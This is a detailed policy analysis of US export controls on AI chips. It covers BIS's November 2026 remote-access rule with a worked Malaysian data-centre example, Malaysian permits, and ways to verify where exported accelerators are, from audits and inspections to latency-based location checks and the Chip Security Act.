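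In its November statement, Taiwan's economy ministry acknowledged the burden on smaller companies, saying that they lack the capacity to comply, have not set up internal programmes, and find it hard to recognise risky foreign deals. The ministry also said that Taiwan's list of restricted parties contains more than 11,660 organisations and people. A company without screening software would struggle to search that list by hand.

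Earthmade paid about $281,000 for each of its 27 servers. If certification cost every firm $200,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, a reseller whose only business that year was 27 servers at that price would spend 2.6 per cent of their value on it, which could be much of its margin. For the assembler in the stock check, with 1,150 servers in one quarter at the same price, the yearly cost would be about 0.06 per cent of that quarter's sales.

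A November editorial in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* proposes spreading the burden of compliance by having the economy ministry advise smaller firms on screening customers, classifying goods and setting up controls, and consider compliance when it awards subsidies and public contracts. Listed companies would have to build export controls into their internal systems and disclose them in their sustainability reports. Advice and shared screening tools are the most useful of these proposals because they cut the cost of compliance without lowering the standard. Favoring compliant firms in public contracts would do little for a reseller that sells only abroad.

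Incumbents might welcome certification for its delays as well as its cost, since they gain from every month that a new entrant waits for the certificate it needs to buy accelerators. The first members of BIS's list of approved designers joined without applying, which shows how a scheme can favor incumbents without any ill intent. A scheme for assemblers should put everyone through the same inspection, publish how long each decision takes, and give refused firms written reasons and a right to appeal. Competitors should have no seat on the panel that decides.

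Concentration would weaken enforcement as well as raise prices. If certification left only four or five assemblers in the trade, officials would have fewer firms to inspect, but customers would depend on each one so heavily that no regulator could realistically suspend it. Keeping a dozen or so mid-sized assemblers in business makes the threat of suspension more credible, which justifies publicly funded advice and shorter trial periods for newcomers.

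## Reviewing an individual sale and its buyer

A firm must decide whether it may fill each order, whether or not it is certified. Suppose a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, orders 250 servers, each with eight H100s, from a Taiwanese assembler that sells under its own brand. The company plans to rent some of the 2,000 chips to a customer with a Chinese parent. Such rentals are common. National Law Review links the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of American accelerators to Chinese companies renting time on chips they could not buy. BIS aimed its November 2026 rule at this trade.

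### The goods, the country and the buyer's parent

The assembler can classify the servers quickly, since any machine containing an H100 falls under 4A090, and checking the destination takes little longer. Since 19 November, BIS has required a licence for accelerators going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. Officials review each application case by case, considering the effect on American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. An honest buyer in Johor could therefore lose a purchase because of how Malaysian officials behave. Sales to Vietnam have better prospects on paper, because BIS presumes approval of sales to countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, as A&O Shearman reports.

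The assembler next finds out who owns the buyer. If the Johor company has a Chinese parent, the sale needs a licence in any country, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. The easier policy for H200-class chips does not help such a buyer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security limited it to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese cloud company thus has a better chance of a licence for chips in Shanghai than for the same chips in Johor. (A&O Shearman's summary of the policy after November gives case-by-case review to some Chinese-headquartered buyers without saying where they must be, so an exporter should check the current wording before giving up.)

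Then the assembler searches the Entity List for every party it can identify, including the freight forwarder and the data centre's tenants. Tenants matter because the company that owns the building may not control the computers in it. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian group. A supplier that checked only YTL would have missed Speedmatrix and Alibaba.

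### American buyers and the Emirates

The five-country requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the exporter must report each such sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report gives the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product's code, name, TPP and quantity.

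An American cloud company in Johor can therefore get servers without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply. BIS gains a running record of who received what, which it lacks for most sales to Europe.

The UAE has its own licence requirement, with an approved list of recipients. In July BIS also promised favourable review of semiconductors and servers for MGX, an Emirati company that is not on the list. The new data-centre control applies even to companies on the list. For example, G42 could receive 2,000 H100s without a licence, but the data-centre operator would need one before renting 800 of them to a Chinese company.

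### The data-centre control

Under the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the goods are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. The control covers the accelerators and servers in 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" goods, and associated software and technology. It does not cover memory sold separately. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a seller who avoids asking may still have it. No licence exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

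To find the total, the exporter adds up the TPP of all the accelerators that these customers can use. As law firms describe it, the limit applies no matter how long a customer has access. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week would exceed it, while one that rents 700 for three years would not. It is less clear whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 chips each count together, because the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "companies" in one part of its explanation and "an entity" in another. A cautious exporter would count their chips together.

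An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" as one. These are sites that share resources and balance workloads as a single pool, and a digital connection is enough to link them. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies the limit to customers from other countries that train AI models for a Chinese company or provide models to one, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it simply by using an intermediary. Under a literal reading, a Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s and sells a chatbot to a Chinese retailer could fall under the control.

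The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. The customer must use the computing power for nothing else, and the exporter must file a report with BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. A shopping company that used its rented chips both to rank products and to generate product descriptions would lose the exclusion. The data-centre operator would have trouble noticing, because it does not normally see what its customers run.

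The control continues after delivery. If a data centre later begins to supply a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if a previous owner imported the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that sell without a licence must warn their customers of this. Otherwise, an operator in France, which could buy the hardware without a licence, might learn of the condition only after breaking it.

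Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to such companies before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman suggests that more than 12 million TPP is a reasonable reading.

### How the answer changes for the Johor order

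Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 chips total 11,994,592 and the 759th crosses the limit, bringing the total to 12,010,416. National Law Review puts the crossing at 758 because it uses a slightly higher figure, 15,832. The difference does not matter here because the operator rents out whole servers, and under either figure it can provide 94 servers and stay below the limit, but not 95.

The table assumes that the Chinese-parent customer uses the 2,000 chips to train ordinary AI models and that, except in the last row, the operator has no other accelerators.

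| Operator and arrangement | Chips the customer can use | TPP (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner, no Chinese customers | 0 | 0 | Licence, because the chips go to Malaysia |
| Malaysian owner | 700 | 11.1 | Licence, because the chips go to Malaysia |
| Malaysian owner | 800 | 12.7 | Licence for Malaysia and under the data-centre control |
| Malaysian owner | 1,200 | 19.0 | The same, and BIS would also apply a 2023 control on sales "for" Chinese companies |
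| Malaysian company with a Chinese parent | Any number | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| American parent | 700 | 11.1 | No licence, but monthly reports |
| American parent | 800 | 12.7 | Licence under the data-centre control |
| American parent, with linked sites in Johor and Thailand | 500 in Johor, 300 in Thailand | 12.7 | Licence under the data-centre control |

For the Malaysian owner, the sale needs a licence because of its destination, whether it is below or above the limit. Officials mainly have to consider whether the servers will stay in Johor, but above the limit they also have to consider what a Chinese company might do with the computing power. The limit matters more for the American owner, because a sale below it requires a monthly report, while a sale above it cannot go ahead without BIS's permission. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced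 AI Chips* (2026) points out that the exclusion for American companies in the five countries does not extend to the data-centre control.

The arrangement can also change after the sale. If the American operator starts with 700 chips for its Chinese customer and the customer asks for another 100 in March, the assembler has no new transaction to review. The operator has to notice that the extra chips would cross the limit and apply for a licence before granting the request. An operator with linked sites would need one central tally, because the sales team in Thailand could cross the limit without knowing what the team in Johor had agreed.

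### Finding out who will use the chips

A note to section 744.24 requires the assembler to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. This is wider than the test for the licence, which depends on headquarters and the ultimate parent. A Singaporean company 30 per cent owned by a Chinese fund might not need a licence, but the data centre should find the fund and the assembler should ask about it. BIS included control because companies might otherwise restructure or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rule.

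If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. This presumption affects colocation companies most, because they rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says such operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the machines, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators in Malaysia. An honest colocation company could therefore create the same presumption as one that is hiding something. It would do better to require tenants, in their leases, to disclose their customers' ownership to suppliers and regulators.

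Before shipping to Johor, the assembler would probably want a file containing:

- the buyer's ownership, traced to the people or listed company at the top
- each tenant's ownership, and the number of chips it may use
- the lease and power contract for the site, which needs about 2.5 megawatts for 250 H100 servers, before cooling
- the operator's other sites and any network that pools them
- the name on the bank transfer, compared with the name on the order

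The power contract guards against a repeat of the Taiwanese case, and the bank transfer guards against a repeat of Earthmade. Neither would reveal that a genuine data centre planned to resell the machines a year later.

A supplier resolves a warning sign by getting evidence that explains it. If a tenant's parent is a shell company in the Cayman Islands, a letter from the tenant denying any Chinese connection adds nothing, because a dishonest tenant would write the same letter. A shareholder register from the shell company's agent, or audited accounts that name the parent, would be better. In its general guidance, BIS tells exporters to hold off or submit the facts in a licence application if they still have concerns after asking.

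### Applying, using an exception or refusing

At this stage the assembler can consider a licence exception, but the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception cannot cover the Johor order because the buyer plans to run the servers. The assembler needs neither an exception nor a licence to sell to an American-owned buyer below the limit.

Otherwise the assembler applies for a licence or turns the order down. An application makes sense when the facts are good but the law requires a licence, as with the Malaysian owner and its 700 rented chips. The assembler should describe the Chinese tenant in the application even though 700 chips are below the limit, since officials could reasonably object if they learned of the tenant later. It should refuse the order when it does not believe the buyer. A licence that BIS grants on false facts gives an exporter little protection, particularly if the exporter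 suspected they were false.

Section 744.24 also lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with the H20. Officials can act on intelligence about a single data centre without publishing it, but other suppliers who don't know about the letter may accept the order in good faith.

### What an exporter must certify for H200s to China

If the customer were a data centre in Shanghai, the exporter would need a different file. The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review of H200-class chips only to applicants who make certain certifications. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence to an applicant who neither provides them nor commits to providing them before export. The laboratory test and the cap on Chinese sales at half of American sales are two of the conditions. Several others concern American customers. The exporter must state how many chips it has shipped for use in the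 United States and show that supplies there are sufficient. It must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

The cap on sales to China can be checked with sales records. If the chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by May had all been H200s, NVIDIA would have needed American sales of about 1.76 million H200s to deliver them. The promise about foundry capacity is harder to test because a foundry can often make several products on the same production line. The exporter therefore has to show what it would have made without Chinese orders.

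The remaining certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must certify that the sale is not forbidden by BIS's controls on military and other prohibited users or uses, and that the Chinese recipient will screen its customers rigorously to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe the recipient's physical security and customer checks, and commit the recipient to limiting the computing power it rents out. It must also list remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

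Such a list could be short for a Chinese company that keeps the chips for its own research, but for a cloud provider in China it would include nearly every customer and grow each day. Tencent and Alibaba, two of the approved buyers, both run large cloud businesses. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but visits in China depend on Beijing's consent, as they do for validated end users. The terms about American supply are therefore easier to enforce than the terms about what happens to the chips in China, although the terms about China matter more for security.

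### Malaysia's permits and disclosure rules

Even with a US licence, the Johor company must comply with Malaysian law. Malaysia controls strategic goods under its Strategic Trade Act 2010, and its trade ministry also requires a permit to export, transit or tranship American high-performance AI chips. The Straits Times dates these requirements to July 2026, though the ministry first announced a permit for such chips in July 2025. The Johor company would need both a Malaysian permit and American permission to sell 50 of its servers to a buyer in Thailand. It would not need the Malaysian permit to install the servers or rent them to a Chinese customer, because the hardware would stay in Malaysia.

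The government has begun preparing rules on what happens inside data centres. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said on 12 November that the law would require operators to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. He later limited the GPU disclosure to chips under US export controls. The ministry also plans to collect information about customers. It has no details from operators yet about customers based in China. Separately, the digital ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

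Until those rules exist, Malaysia relies mainly on telling operators to follow American ones. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that Johari said in November the ministry would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. The US rule was by then about to take effect, and operators with Chinese customers get no extra time while the two governments correspond. Malaysia has also promised to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve companies that Washington has blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

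Johari wants evidence of illegal resale before acting. In CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, the minister says Malaysia has yet to receive proof that tenants re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and asks for the names and shipping manifests. That is fair as criminal procedure, but a government that does not record which chips are in which data centre, or who uses them, is unlikely to find such evidence itself. The planned disclosure would help most if the ministry collected serial numbers as well as the number of chips. Operators will probably share customer names only if they trust the ministry to keep them from competitors, and Royce Tan suggests starting with a confidential reporting system.

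Malaysia has strong reasons to move quickly. BIS considers a country's export controls when it decides on licences, and it has threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the US system for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Better records in Kuala Lumpur could so make it easier for honest operators in Johor to buy accelerators.

### Whether the limit is too low

WilmerHale calls the 12 million limit "notably low" and expects more companies to reach it than would have reached the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, which let a buyer receive more than twice as much without a licence. The two limits are not directly comparable, however, because the Diffusion Rule counted everything one customer received in a year, while the new limit counts only what Chinese and similar companies can use. An operator in France could install 100,000 H100s for European customers and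 stay far below the new limit.

For operators with Chinese customers, though, the limit is small. Five of NVIDIA's 72-chip Blackwell racks exceed it, as do four of the newer Blackwell Ultra racks. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Now 95 H100 servers are enough to exceed the limit, and they draw about one megawatt before cooling.

A better test is what a Chinese developer could do with computing power just under the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A company renting 758 H100s could repeat that run in about five months if its software were as efficient. A developer could therefore still train a model like the best Chinese one of late 2024, but catching up with today's leading models would be very slow. As a way to slow Chinese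 developers' progress, a limit of 12 million TPP does not look too strict. It is harsher on companies that only want to run a finished model for customers in Southeast Asia, and they have a good argument for quick licences.

The control's weaker part is that its limit applies separately to each data centre or linked group. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators and have 2,100 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3, without any operator crossing the limit. Training one model across the three would be slow and awkward, and BIS might argue that doing so linked the sites, but the company could easily use them for separate experiments. No single supplier would see the total. BIS could find it only by comparing customer lists from many data centres, which licence applications alone would not provide.

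### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing power

Critics also doubt that BIS has authority to do all of this. In January 2009 the agency advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not enacted. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government.

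BIS has a reasonable argument for its authority over new sales and new customers. It licenses the hardware, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. When a data centre switches 800 H100s from a Malaysian bank to a Chinese AI company, something like an in-country transfer has happened even though the chips have not moved. The argument is much weaker for a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024, because neither the end use nor the end user has changed. WilmerHale observes that BIS has not identified the prohibition that a licence for such a service would lift. BIS can still refuse to license the operator's next shipment, so most operators that want more American chips will probably apply, even if their lawyers doubt the theory.

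The sharpest dispute concerns sales before November 2026. Since October 2023, a separate control in section 744.23 has required a licence for accelerators exported "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS now says this has always covered chips that a Chinese company bought through someone else, and chips in a foreign data centre where it had remote use of more than half of the computing power. BIS advises that companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

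This half-share test has no minimum size. In a data centre with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese customer using 600 has 9.5 million TPP, below the new limit, but under BIS's reading the sale of those chips needed a licence in 2024. National Law Review calls this reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

The old opinions do not quite contradict BIS, because they concerned whether the cloud service was an export, while section 744.23 concerns the sale of the chips used to provide it. But few companies would have drawn that distinction in 2024, and the 50 per cent figure seems to have first appeared in the explanation of the new rule. A court would probably ask whether an exporter had fair warning. BIS would have a much stronger case against a Chinese company that secretly paid for servers through a Malaysian buyer than against a cloud company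 that openly rented out machines it had chosen and bought for itself.

Companies that disclose an old rental may be conceding that it was illegal, but keeping quiet risks a penalty if BIS's reading prevails. BIS could resolve this by promising not to penalise openly documented rentals from before 19 November 2026. It could then concentrate on hidden purchases, and would probably learn more about who has been using the chips. Companies can raise this in public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

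## Checking where the hardware is after delivery

Suppose BIS grants the licence for the Johor order and 250 servers arrive at the data centre. The licence names the place and the users, but six months later BIS has no routine way of knowing whether the machines are still there. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Tao Burga made the same point about chip exports in general. Gigabyte learned from a loan filing that its rack was in Shanghai.

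To check where exported chips are, an official could ask the owner, compare serial numbers with records, send an inspector, or time how long the chips take to answer a signal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares six versions of these checks that could be in use within about a year. Grunewald is at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, and Avellar is an independent researcher. They assume that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so they prefer checks that exporters or accredited private auditors can do, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

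| Check | What the checker does | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, waybills and warehouse records | Low | Slight |
| On-site inspection | Visits and reads serial numbers | High | Heavy |
| Fixed cameras | Watches the server room remotely | Medium | Some, for the set-up |
| Directed video tour | Tells staff with a camera where to go | Medium | Moderate |
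| Return request | Asks for particular chips back at short notice | High | Moderate |
| Reply timing | Measures how fast a chip answers a known server | High | Slight |

The ratings are judgements, and the last two checks are untried in export control.

### Declarations and serial numbers

The cheapest check is to have the owner declare the serial number and address of each accelerator every few months. BIS can require this as a licence term. A dishonest owner will lie, but a false statement to BIS is itself a violation and is easier to prove than a smuggling plot.

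An auditor can test a declaration only against a list compiled by someone else. BIS has the quantities in licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these total past shipments and do not show what is in a building today. The EAR's general record-keeping rules don't require stock logs either. BIS had begun to fill the gap with two schemes. Data-centre validated end users had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Diffusion Rule's national version of that scheme also required applicants to be able to show that chips had not left the country, as Burga describes, and named reply timing as one possible method. Both schemes ended in November 2026, so BIS would now have to write such terms into individual licences.

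In a serial-number audit, the checker picks chips at random from the designer's delivery list and asks for each chip's purchase order, air waybill, warehouse receipt and any licence. The paper trail is short when a data centre buys directly from a large assembler, but much longer when the chips pass through resellers, because a handful of big distributors supply a great many small firms in many countries. Smugglers can also forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald expect this check to catch only smugglers of low or moderate skill, and it is probably most useful for choosing which sites to visit.

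Neither method covers hardware in transit. US authorities have sometimes hidden tracking devices in the packaging of AI servers, including machines from Dell and Supermicro, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters story. The trackers help investigators who already suspect a shipment, but they stop being useful once someone unpacks the crate.

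### Inspections and ordinary end-use checks

BIS already inspects some buyers under its ordinary licensing system. Officials can visit before deciding on an application (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). If BIS cannot confirm that a company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List, and suppliers then cannot use licence exceptions for that customer. Under a timetable set in October 2022, BIS begins moving a company towards the Unverified List if the local government blocks a visit for 60 days, and towards the Entity List after another 60 days.

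These checks have had some success with AI hardware, since ALX Solutions failed one in Singapore. But BIS designed them for all dual-use goods, and an inspector usually comes only once. A milling machine bolted to a factory floor will probably still be there a year later, but a tray of eight accelerators fits in the back of a van, so one visit is weak evidence of where the tray will be three months later.

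An operator that knows an inspection is coming can also prepare for it. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case are one example, and Avellar and Grunewald note that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors get in advance the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany them, check the labels for tampering, and check that the equipment works. The best confirmation is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the cryptographic key inside it, a test that a replica with a copied sticker can't pass.

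Surprise visits give the buyer less time to prepare, but they are hard to arrange abroad. American officials generally need the host government's cooperation, and each extra person who knows about a visit makes it more likely that the buyer will find out. If the sales contract gave a private auditor a right of entry, the auditor could come at shorter notice.

Inspecting by video costs less than travelling to the site. Cameras can stay in the server room, or an auditor on a live call can tell an employee which rack to open and ask for something unscripted, such as holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods below a visit because an operator could stage the scene or substitute synthetic video. They model the fixed cameras on nuclear safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps cameras in housings that show signs of tampering. They also note that the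 IAEA's early routine inspections of facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. An inspector in Johor could likewise count every chip in one building correctly and still miss chips that never arrived there.

Return requests avoid the travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would need a central register of owners, secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

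They argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centres already replace failed chips. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of a fleet of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators a year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would need 45 replacements a year. Whether requests on that scale would catch anyone depends on how many chips are missing.

### How many chips to inspect

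Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 accelerators and 1 per cent of them, 100 chips, are missing. An inspector picks serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see each one. As with the dummies in the assembler's stock check, the chance that a sample of *n* reveals nothing is roughly 0.99ⁿ, and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip requires that figure to fall to 0.05:

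n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

The exact answer is slightly smaller, 294, because the inspector doesn't check the same chip twice. If each check takes five minutes, which is a guess, one person could finish in about three working days.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Sample for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (10 per cent) | 29 |
| 500 (5 per cent) | 59 |
| 100 (1 per cent) | 294 |
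| 10 (0.1 per cent) | 2,588 |

The number of chips an inspector must check depends much less on the size of the fleet than on the share that is missing. The Johor site has only 2,000 chips, but the inspector would still need to see 277 to detect a 1 per cent loss. Small sites therefore take nearly as much work to check as large ones.

The 45 return requests would have about a 36 per cent chance of exposing the loss of 1 per cent of the fleet, and a 99 per cent chance if a tenth were missing. A programme small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary repairs would therefore be likely to detect wholesale diversion but would often miss small, steady losses. Prosecutors describe wholesale diversion in most of the cases so far.

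The calculation assumes that chips go missing one by one, but smugglers usually take whole servers. Suppose 13 of the site's 1,250 servers are missing, each with eight chips. An inspector who picks 37 servers at random and checks every serial number covers 296 chips, but has only about a one-in-three chance of picking a missing server. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 257 servers, though checking one chip in each would be enough. An inspection contract should therefore specify how many servers to check.

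### Timing a reply

Reply timing can run daily without a site visit. A modern accelerator contains a unique secret key that it can use to sign messages, a process called attestation. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time.

No signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

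greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the Johor data centre in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away, so it is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds over optical fibre. Even a radio signal, travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300 km per millisecond), would take about 17 milliseconds.

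The chip could be much closer than 200 km, however. If the data centre is 30 km from the landmark, light covers the round trip in 0.3 milliseconds, and the rest of the 2 milliseconds goes on routers, cables that don't run straight, and the chip's own calculation. These all add delay, and the signal can't travel faster than light, so the measurement gives only a maximum distance. A reply after 30 milliseconds would be almost useless, since it could come from Johor over a congested line or from Shenzhen over a good one.

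Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but estimates of the accuracy vary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (100 km) with a dozen or more landmarks. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that also supports the bill, gives about 50 miles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). None of these is accurate enough to separate two neighbouring data centres or reliably tell Johor from Singapore. But as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* pointed out in 2024, showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier than finding it, and matters most for export control.

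Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price Earthmade paid, $12.5 million would buy about 44 servers. Chipmakers could easily afford the firmware and the network. CSET finds timing more cost-effective than inspections and recommends using it with a small number of physical visits.

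The method has limits that money won't remove:

- It works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot see a server in a container or a warehouse. Most of the alleged diversions happened at that stage.
- An adversary who controls the network can distort the measurements, and so could anyone who took over a landmark.
- The signature depends on a secret that stays secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware, which identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests.
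- It gives the chip's location and reveals nothing about who is using it, so it is no help with the remote rentals that BIS restricted in November.

The first limit is less serious than it looks if a chip's failure to respond has consequences. A licence could require each chip to respond to a location check within, say, 30 days of delivery. The 74 servers that allegedly went from Taiwan to China would then have stood out within a month, because none would have responded from the space that Flying Tiger had rented. Officials would have to allow for broken chips and for data centres that stay offline for security reasons, and they would need to visit those data centres.

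### Putting a radio in the chip

Reply timing is imprecise because a chip in the right place can take varying amounts of time to reply. If it sometimes takes 5 milliseconds and sometimes 15, the checker has to accept 15, and the extra 10 milliseconds could let a chip up to 1,000 km further away pass. Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University designed 5G CATS to reduce this margin.

One proposal would put a 5G radio, an encryption unit and a locking circuit inside the same package as the processor, so that the reply never passes through the owner's computer or network cards. Each approved data centre would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company. At random moments the checker sends a challenge through that cell. The chip's encrypted reply includes the identity of the cell, which the checker compares with the phone company's records. A chip that answers correctly and in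 time gets a short "lease" to keep computing. If it misses a check, it stops when the lease runs out and starts again after the next successful check. A chip that misses nine or more of its last 1,000 checks is flagged, which should happen to a compliant chip by chance only about once in a million such runs.

In simulation, honest replies on this system varied by 2.60 milliseconds, compared with 39.28 on ordinary 5G. The hidden distance follows from the same physics:

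hidden distance = 200 km × 2.60 ÷ 2 = 260 km

That agrees with the simulation, in which the checker rejected every reply forwarded from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every forwarded reply only once the distance reached 2,000 km. Rajaraman and colleagues call the formula an estimate and do not offer it as a security guarantee.

These numbers all come from a software simulation of a cell that served one device and carried no other traffic, while a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The simulation also left out the design's comparison with the phone company's records. The design assumes that nobody can open the package and tamper with it, and that the phone company is honest. It needs a new package for every chip and a private cell at every site, so it could not help with accelerators already in use, and designers would take years to bring it into production. It is best regarded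 as a research direction. Ordinary reply timing is less precise, but for a country as far away as China, an uncertainty of a few hundred kilometres is often tolerable.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Avellar and Grunewald report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

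The Commerce Department would have to require location verification using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, but the bill does not specify which ones. CSIS lists periodic check-ins with a server, software authentication and export certificates as possible techniques. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says on-site audits would also count, which would suit data centres without an internet connection. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* interprets this as leaving the choice to companies. In practice, Commerce would decide which methods satisfy the law, so the strength of the system would depend mostly on Commerce's rules. If Commerce accepted an annual visit arranged weeks ahead, the bill would add little to what happened in the Supermicro case.

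Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. This may be the most useful requirement in the short term, because it needs no technology. A company that turned down a suspicious buyer, or traced a serial number to the wrong country, would have to report it rather than keep it private. The bill also directs Commerce to study further safeguards against theft and misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

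Congress has not yet passed the bill, but its leaders have agreed to put it in the final 2027 defence package along with the AI OVERWATCH Act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", citing people familiar with the talks. Negotiators had not released the text by 5 December, so the exact changes are unknown.

Eastland describes the measure as requiring a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Inventory monitoring may be another name for the audits that the bill already allowed. If it is broader, Commerce should require serial numbers from the chip designer and auditors who choose their own samples. Otherwise, owners could comply by reporting their own stock.

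### The industry's objections and NVIDIA's own tool

Eastland recalls that an industry group including NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argued in May 2025 that the proposal did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. Security is another concern. NVIDIA has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and a foreign buyer might well hesitate over a chip that responds to an American server.

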